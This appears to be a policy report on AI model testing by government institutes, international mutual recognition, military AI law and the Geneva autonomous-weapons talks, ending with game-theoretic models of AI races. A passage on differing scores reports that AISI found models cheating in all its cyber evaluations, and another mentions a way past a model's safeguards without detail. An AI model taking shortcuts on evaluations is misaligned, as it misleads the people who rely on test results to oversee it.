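The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also depends on developers' consent. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI does not need an agreement when a company publishes its model's weights. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights.

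CAISI has been less stable than AISI. In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new head, the researcher Collin Burns, after four days, as the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the commerce secretary. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI did publish again that summer, in a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But by August, Khanna was complaining that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

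On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the most sensitive tests to other agencies. Under the order, the government develops classified benchmarks of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

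Officials showed the companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, and that a developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", although both terms help determine which models it covers. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but it is harder to justify withholding the definitions or the names of the partners that get early access.

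### A binding power outside the institutes

The government's strongest action that summer did not depend on the new framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A warning from Amazon, which had told officials how a user could get past Fable's safeguards, reportedly prompted the government's action.

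Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Anthropic strengthened its filters and agreed to work with officials on security. Fable returned at the start of July in what Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared. The public got the model on 9 July.

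Two leading developers therefore changed their releases within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing power. The US government can bind a developer when it wants to, but it did so through a law about foreign access and had not published a limit that Anthropic could test Fable against beforehand.

### Do these bodies test the state's own AI?

The institutes mostly test the models that companies sell. AISI's published work rarely covers how ministries use models, although Britain's defence ministry has promised to explore rapid evaluations with it. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency. That brings CAISI closer to testing government uses of AI, though probably office software rather than weapons. The June order covers the assessment of developers' models but does not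 make anyone responsible for testing military systems that contain them.

These cyber tests still matter to the armed forces, because eight companies have agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An institute may find a fault in a model before the military uses it, but the tests would not catch an error like the one in Minab.

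The NSA is also in an awkward position to judge models, because part of its job is to collect intelligence from foreign networks and it may want to use the capabilities that worry its testers. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

### Why the same model gets different scores

Institutes in several countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not among its founding members. In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. According to AISI, a July 2025 exercise covered AI agents, particularly leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The purpose was to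 improve testing methods, and no government approved or rejected a model as a result.

AISI's results suggest how much two careful teams could differ. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that a newer version later completed it in six of ten, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The newer version may well be better, but chance alone could also produce a gap that large. If two teams each made ten attempts with the same model, and it succeeded 45% of the time, their results would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. If the two countries rejected any model that succeeded in at least half of its attempts, one might reject it and the other accept it.

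More attempts would fix this. With 100 attempts each, the teams' results would rarely differ by more than 14 percentage points by chance alone. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 100 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, which any government can afford.

Differences in method are harder to remove. One is the limit on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can read and write in each run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a team that stopped every run at 50 million would probably have recorded at least half of them as failures. AISI has found that raising these limits changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

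Teams may also give the model different tools, word the task differently, or leave some safeguards on. They may disagree about what counts as success. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and a team that checks only whether the model reached the goal will report a higher score than one that reads the record and rejects shortcuts. The same name can also refer to different versions of a model, as with Mythos Preview. A common test method has to settle all these points before scores from London and Seoul can be compared.

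### Accepting another country's results

Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety working group of China's standards committee TC260, has raised the idea of mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. This can be limited to measurements, so China could accept a British finding that a model completes a range in 60% of attempts and still permit a model that Britain would reject. Recognising each other's approvals is much harder, because the two governments must also agree on how much risk is acceptable.

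Laboratories in other fields prepare for mutual recognition by measuring identical samples and comparing results. An open-weight model would make a good sample because every team can run an identical copy. Each side could keep its test questions secret and still use the shared model to show that its tests are about as hard as the other side's. AISI and CAISI have already assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested American models.

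States would find it harder to trust each other's testers. A foreign government can't recognise a result from the classified American benchmarks without knowing how officials obtained it. NIST also says CAISI's tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards for AI, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt CAISI's verdict on a Chinese model. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because it builds models itself.

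### Who can penalise a breach?

Agreement on a test binds nobody unless someone can act on the result. The table ranks the main instruments from firmest to weakest.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Who can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | The European Commission, with fines or restrictions on sale |
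| Procurement terms | Whatever the contract requires | The buyer, by ending the contract |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organised process for managing AI risks | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments | Published limits on risk, and no release above them | Nobody |

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act excludes purely military AI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a case in the four months it has had these powers.

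Procurement terms can work faster because a buyer can stop paying. But the buyer can also waive them, and what they require depends on what the buyer wants. The Pentagon, for example, used its contract with Anthropic to demand fewer restrictions.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard, and companies can be certified under it in many countries. Auditors check whether a company has assigned responsibilities for AI, assessed risks and corrected problems, but they do not measure how often its model fails. A well-organised company could therefore hold the certificate and still sell a dangerous model. Governments could give the standard more force by requiring it in contracts, but they would still need to test the product.

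The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

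On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor on time, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method and no common auditor appointed by the government, so the six auditors could each apply a different standard.

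A company that falsely claimed to comply might face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors. The lawsuit would be over the false claim, so a company could avoid it by claiming less. American states have gone further than the Accord. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put many of the same principles into federal law.

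The Seoul commitments are stricter on paper. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies and laboratories promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Most of the large American signatories did so by then or in the following months. Z.AI, the only Chinese company among the original 16, published its framework for open-weight models 21 months after the deadline.

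The signatories also judge their own compliance. In August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published enough safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments, and there was no body to decide who was right. The Accord ranks slightly higher in the table because it has dated steps and calls for an outside auditor. The Seoul commitments' inclusion of a state developer is still worth copying. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi state laboratory, signed them alongside the companies, so a state's own developer can accept the same promises as private ones.

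### How civil aviation does it

In civil aviation, common safety rules work across borders even though no world authority can fine an airline. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. A national regulator certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly, and other states must recognise the certificate if the standards behind it meet the agreed minimum. ICAO audits the national regulators. States enforce the system by refusing entry to airlines, and the EU publishes a list of banned airlines. An airline that wants to fly to the EU therefore has a strong commercial reason to meet the rules.

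A safety certificate is only as reliable as the regulator that issues it. American officials had left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people, and in March 2019 China grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European and Chinese regulators then did their own reviews before they let it fly again. If countries recognised each other's AI tests, they would need a similar way to stop accepting another country's results. They would need it more often, because developers replace their models within months, while an aircraft design can stay in service for decades. Banning a model would also work less well than grounding an aircraft, because anybody can download an open-weight model.

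The Chicago Convention does not apply to state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service. States promise only to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. This exemption probably made the treaty easier to accept, and it has not prevented high standards for airliners. A common standard for commercial AI could likewise be useful even if it exempted all military systems.

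Military aircraft can still benefit from civil rules. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker derives from the Boeing 767, and the civil regulator certified the basic aircraft. Some of the tanker's worst faults were in a military addition, the camera system that operators use to guide the refuelling boom. Similarly, civilian tests of a commercial language model do not cover what the armed forces add when they use it in a targeting system.

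## What do existing international rules require of states themselves?

The law of armed conflict applies to states' armed forces, whereas the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military AI. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the rule of precaution, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states these rules most fully. Most governments that have not joined the treaty, including that of the United States, accept the core rules as customary law.

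A commander has these duties whether an analyst or a program suggested the target. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school is in military use must presume that it is not. That presumption would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because the target database listed the site as a military compound and nobody seems to have doubted it. The duty of precaution is more relevant. Whether American officers broke it depends on which checks were feasible with a thousand targets to strike in one day, although an attacker who chooses the day can usually make time for more checks.

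None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and a rate that is tolerable in one place may be unacceptable in another. Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In a desert where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it raises 450 correct alarms and five false ones. In a town where only ten of 1,000 vehicles are military, it raises nine correct alarms and about ten false ones. If a weapon fired on every alarm, nearly all of its targets in the desert would be military, but more than half in the town would be civilian. A lawyer reviewing the weapon therefore needs to know where the army will use it as well as how it scored in tests.

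### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the Protocol is the closest thing in binding law to a duty to test. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can assess an artillery shell using data on its accuracy and the wounds it causes, and their conclusion holds as long as the shell stays the same.

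An autonomous weapon requires more evidence. Reviewers need to know what it will attack, how often it makes mistakes in the conditions where it is meant to be used, and whether its operators can limit where and for how long it searches for targets. The international experts whose 22 practices CNAS summarised recommended designing tests to support these legal reviews. Article 36 itself does not mention tests, so a state could in theory base its conclusion on the manufacturer's claims alone.

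A target's status can also change faster than the weapon's classification of it. In a *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to carrying civilians. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas the bus was one only because of its use. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This would make reviewers' work easier, since they could test whether a weapon recognises tanks without also having to test whether it can identify how a bus is being used.

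Lawyers who approve a weapon that keeps learning in the field are also approving versions that do not exist yet. They can sensibly do that only if engineers have set limits that the learning cannot change, such as the list of target types, and testers have tried to break those limits. An army can avoid the problem by switching off learning before it fields the weapon.

Updates are more common and harder to avoid. The Protocol does not define when a modified weapon becomes a new one. Suppose engineers retrain the detector so that it finds 95% of military vehicles but wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In the town, false alarms would double to about 20, while correct ones would rise only from nine to nine or ten. About two thirds of the alarms would then be false, so a careful reviewer would reopen the case even if the engineers regarded the update as a small improvement.

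Diplomats argued over this point in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons described below. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records a dispute over whether a modification should need review when its effect is "substantial" or when it is "material". Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use that standard. Under either word, each state would still decide for itself whether a rise in false alarms from one to two in a hundred is big enough to require review.

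Article 36 may not cover targeting software. Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, and lawyers disagree about whether such software is a "means or method of warfare". If it isn't, a state can adopt it without review under the Protocol, even if officers follow nearly all of its recommendations.

### Who has to do reviews, and who can see them

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not, though the Pentagon has long reviewed its weapons under its own policy. According to the same transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva group that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones.

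No party has to publish its reviews, or even disclose that it has done one. At most a few dozen states are known to have a formal procedure, and published reviews are rarer still. One of the few is an American review of the combat shotgun, which an army law journal printed in 1997. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether China or Russia has reviewed a particular autonomous weapon, or what either would regard as a failed review. Britain argued in Geneva that the most valuable part of the draft on legal reviews was that it encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily. Such exchanges would mainly help states without a procedure to set one up.

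### What the European exemptions leave

The EU's AI Act is far more detailed than Article 36, but Article 2(3) excludes most of the systems that matter here. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a company. Article 2(3) also leaves the member states' powers over national security unchanged.

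The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to a drone detector that only an army uses, but if border police use the same detector for ordinary policing, that use falls under the Act and the supplier has to comply with the rules for it. The article exempts only AI *systems*, so a company that sells a general-purpose *model* in the EU still has its duties as a model developer when an army is one of its customers.

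A government could also label a system "national security" to escape the rules. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled in surveillance cases that member states cannot avoid EU law simply by invoking national security. Those cases concerned duties imposed on private telecoms companies, so they may do little to constrain a ministry that runs its own software.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It is one of the few international agreements that directly mention testing by public bodies. Under Article 16, states that join must require tests of AI systems "where appropriate" before first use and after significant modifications. But Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. A state also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as they comply with international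 law and respect democratic institutions.

The two European texts therefore still cover a good deal of government AI, including most police tools and the software that decides welfare claims, but hardly any of the military systems described so far. Member states may test targeting systems properly, but neither text requires them to.

### Promises about military AI

Since 2020, governments have tried to fill this gap with voluntary texts. The most detailed on testing is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It says that states endorsing it should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for well-defined uses and throughout its life. They should also check that critical safety features have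 not got worse in systems that learn or update continuously, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes another commitment, which is to make methods, data and documentation "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". These auditors work inside the defence ministry, so an endorsing state does not have to show anything to its allies or its parliament.

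By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including most of America's European allies, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, but not China or Russia. The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn from it, but American policy has moved away from it. The declaration calls for rigorous testing and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, whereas Hegseth's January 2026 memo prioritises speed. As Grantland and colleagues note, the administration complained in its July 2025 AI plan that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulations.

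A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support. The Hague meeting in February 2023 produced a short call to action that both the United States and China backed. At Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a longer "blueprint", but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. That text emphasises human responsibility, risk assessments, robust testing and training, and encourages states to share information about their oversight where national security permits.

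| Text | Legal force | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Voluntary | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| Geneva expert report, September 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

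NATO's members share a narrower set of commitments. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for its use of AI, closely modelled on the Pentagon's five. Under the reliability principle, AI systems should have well-defined uses and undergo testing and assurance within those uses "across their entire life cycle", through NATO or national certification. NATO also buys AI for itself, so it could show how such testing works in practice. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its operational command, about six months after setting out what it needed. It is not known to have published any test of that system against the six principles.

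The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to such systems throughout their life and asked states for their views, but it did not prescribe any test. A year later the Assembly called on states to finish a set of draft rules on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia and Israel were among the few states that voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how isolated an objector is.

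### The decision in Geneva

Those draft rules fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 writing possible "elements" of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its report in early September 2026, and the full conference met from 16 November to decide what to do with it.

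On 21 November, the conference gave a new expert group two years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts can make recommendations on this, including whether the text should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the others settled for "develop". Governments can more easily claim later, under this softer wording, that they never agreed to write a treaty.

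Most states wanted more, but the number depends on what is being counted. The ICRC cites 163 states that supported a General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) gives a lower figure of 76 for states that had asked for negotiations under the convention itself, 70 of them parties to it. Those 70 make up 55% of the convention's 128 parties, which would be enough to win a majority vote, but the parties decide by consensus.

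Russia was the most determined opponent. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate argued that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons may reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). In November, Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda.

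KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a five-year period for drafting non-binding guidelines. American diplomats had argued in September that the remaining legal and technical questions would require several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups. This argument has some merit, since the experts had not settled how to review modified weapons. But the talks have gone on for more than a decade, and a five-year plan for optional guidelines would mostly have delayed a decision about whether to have rules. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, nevertheless thought the Americans were looking for a compromise, while the Russians were not acting in good faith.

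China's position was milder in tone. In September its delegate supported "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept, and Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This position may commit China to little. In a 2022 paper for the same convention, it described the weapons it considers unacceptable as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. If a weapon must have all five features to be considered unacceptable, any weapon that can be switched off would remain legal.

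Reports differ on whether France and Germany support binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) includes them among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for such rules, whereas Antena 3's summary lists them among the opponents of binding law. France took a position between these in September, when its delegate was willing to see negotiations begin but offered to accept any mandate that could win consensus.

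Even a binding protocol would take years to take effect. Under the convention, a new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The ban on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took effect in July 1998. At the same pace, a protocol agreed in November 2028 would take effect in August 2031. It would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia and the United States could avoid its obligations by not joining.

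### Does the Geneva text contain a duty to test?

Earlier drafts came fairly close to a testing requirement. Under the experts' provisional version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" test and evaluate weapons, including through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", to make sure that people understand the weapons' abilities and limits. States should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon picks its targets, and prevent weapons from significantly changing the parameters of their mission by learning in real time. These are sensible engineering requirements, but the word "should" made them advice. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the words that separated this section from states' legal obligations, so that the section could become the basis of binding rules.

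By July a new draft called for weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, and to be tested in realistic and variable surroundings. The ICRC considered these requirements essential. But "adequately" was still open to wide interpretation, so one state could accept a 1% error rate and another 10%, and both could claim to comply.

Delegates then argued over single words. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the simulations to be "realistic". Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because an army can sometimes establish a weapon's performance by other means. That is a fair point, since a live trial usually gives better evidence than a simulation. Several states, including Singapore, wanted to require only "adequate" or "sufficient" predictability.

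On the last day the United States and Russia secured much larger cuts. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two delegations removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Americans may have objected to that requirement because the text concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator, and a rule that someone must approve every target would in effect ban their distinctive use. No similar reason explains the loss of "reliable", since a commander gains nothing from an unreliable weapon, as Ukraine's delegate had pointed out.

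The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it covers legal reviews. But it is not binding, so its provisions on testing are only recommendations. Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and that each state will conduct legal reviews under its existing duties, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. A week later, France said that the technical characteristics of tests needed further discussion. The new group can therefore restore a real testing requirement, but only with the consent of the two states that have just weakened the old one.

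The group could start with three questions that the drafts left open: who runs the tests, which results count as a failure, and which updates require new tests. Even with good answers, the text would not cover software like Maven, because it applies only to systems that can engage a target themselves. It would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab.

### Has a voluntary norm changed what any state does?

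There is no publicly documented case of a state rewriting a directive, paying for a test range or repeating a trial and giving one of these texts as its reason. Such cases may exist, because ministries rarely explain their internal decisions and much of the relevant work is secret. But governments like to advertise that they keep their promises, so such a case would probably have become known.

Judging by the dates, national policy seems to have shaped international texts more than the reverse. The Pentagon adopted its principles in 2020, and NATO's followed in 2021. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023, a few weeks before the United States launched the Political Declaration, so Washington was asking others to accept what it already required of itself. Britain published its own principles for military AI in 2022, before the declaration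 existed. Its detailed 2024 directive puts those principles into practice, and Britain would very likely have written it without the declaration.

France endorsed the declaration and, according to Grantland and colleagues, plans to invest €2 billion in military AI by 2030. French ministers justify the spending by citing operational superiority and independence from foreign suppliers. Grantland and colleagues also warn of risks where standards for auditing, testing and oversight are unclear.

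The United States offers the clearest evidence that endorsing the declaration does not protect testing. It wrote the declaration and, as far as is known, still endorsed it when Hegseth cut the operational test office. GAO's audit also found gaps between the Pentagon's AI projects and its own tenets. If a government does not reliably follow its own policy, an international promise based on that policy is unlikely to make it do so.

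Voluntary texts may do more for countries that had no rules of their own. A small defence ministry can copy a clause on testing instead of writing one, and an official who wants a longer trial can point to a promise the minister has signed. This has plausibly happened in at least one of the dozens of endorsing states. Later negotiators can also build on a shared text. India, for example, described the September elements as building on and "concretizing" the 11 guiding principles that the Geneva group had agreed years earlier.

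The ban on landmines is the usual example of a norm that influences even states that reject it. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but over time it stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpiles, as WGCU notes. However, that treaty was binding on its members, and it banned an object that journalists and deminers can find in the ground, whereas a skipped AI test leaves no such object to find. The ban has also weakened, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the treaty because they fear Russia.

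A voluntary norm on testing would be more credible if states reported what they did about it. In September, India proposed that states also use the Geneva group to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home, and the experts whose work CNAS summarised wanted states to publish parts of their approach to testing. Without showing an enemy how to evade its systems, a ministry could state which clause of its rules requires a legal review, how many AI systems it reviewed that year, how many it rejected or restricted, and how many it reviewed again after an update.

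## Do rival states have reason to accept a common standard?

Many people doubt that competing states will ever share a safety standard, because a ministry that published figures on how carefully it works would also show its rivals how much time they could gain by being less careful. They argue that testing takes time and the first state with a powerful system may gain a lasting advantage, so each state cuts its testing because it expects the others to do the same. Formal models show when this argument holds and when it fails.

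### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the best-known model of a race to build powerful AI. In it, *n* teams compete to be first. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

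A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, don't know their own or each other's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. Its rival's expected payoff falls to 0.32, which gives the rival a reason to cut safety too.

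The cuts stop when another small cut, *ε*, no longer pays. Such a cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or total safety if that number is above 1.

In the example, both teams end up at *s* = 1/2. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

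More information makes things worse in this example. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. A leader at 0.7 with a rival at 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the rival could win by dropping all precautions. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this and other cases.

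| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, with enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same, with capability twice as important (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, as does a technology in which skill matters more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually increase it.

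The model gives some support to both sides of the argument over American chip controls. A larger lead lets the leader be more careful, as supporters of the controls hope. But the controls probably also increase enmity, which makes the leader less careful. When capabilities are public, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could also agree to move away from the equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice alone. A common standard could do this by setting a minimum safety level. Suppose the two teams in the first example agree on 0.9. Each then expects a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.25. A team that secretly broke the agreement would do best with a safety level of about 0.75, which would raise its payoff only to about 0.48. This gain is small enough that a modest chance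 of being caught and losing the agreement would outweigh it if the teams expected to keep dealing with each other.

The model has a single round and one winner, whereas governments field new AI models every month and can respond to what a rival does. It also assumes that safety always slows development, although GAO's comparison with leading companies suggests that early testing can save time. Finally, it assumes that a disaster destroys everything the teams were competing for. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model can also describe lesser disasters, but the winner then has less to lose from its own carelessness.

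In later models, the race is a long series of choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patience all favour pacing over racing. Yet racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is compatible with the older result that ignorance is safer, because that result comes from a model where nobody has an agreement to keep. States are closer to the firms in a long race, which need to notice when a rival speeds up.

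### The same choice as two different games

A simpler game shows how much depends on what governments believe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each choose between safe and unsafe development. If both are safe, each gets 59 points. If both are unsafe, each gets 68. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 121.6 and the safe player gets 5.4. However, an unsafe player loses everything with probability *p*. The table shows what one player can expect at two values of *p*.

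| Its choice | Rival safe, *p* = 0.3 | Rival unsafe, *p* = 0.3 | Rival safe, *p* = 0.6 | Rival unsafe, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 85.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 27.2 |

At *p* = 0.3 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe development gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both choose it and get 47.6 each, when they would get 59 each if both developed safely. A promise to develop safely is worthless here unless somebody can detect and punish a breach.

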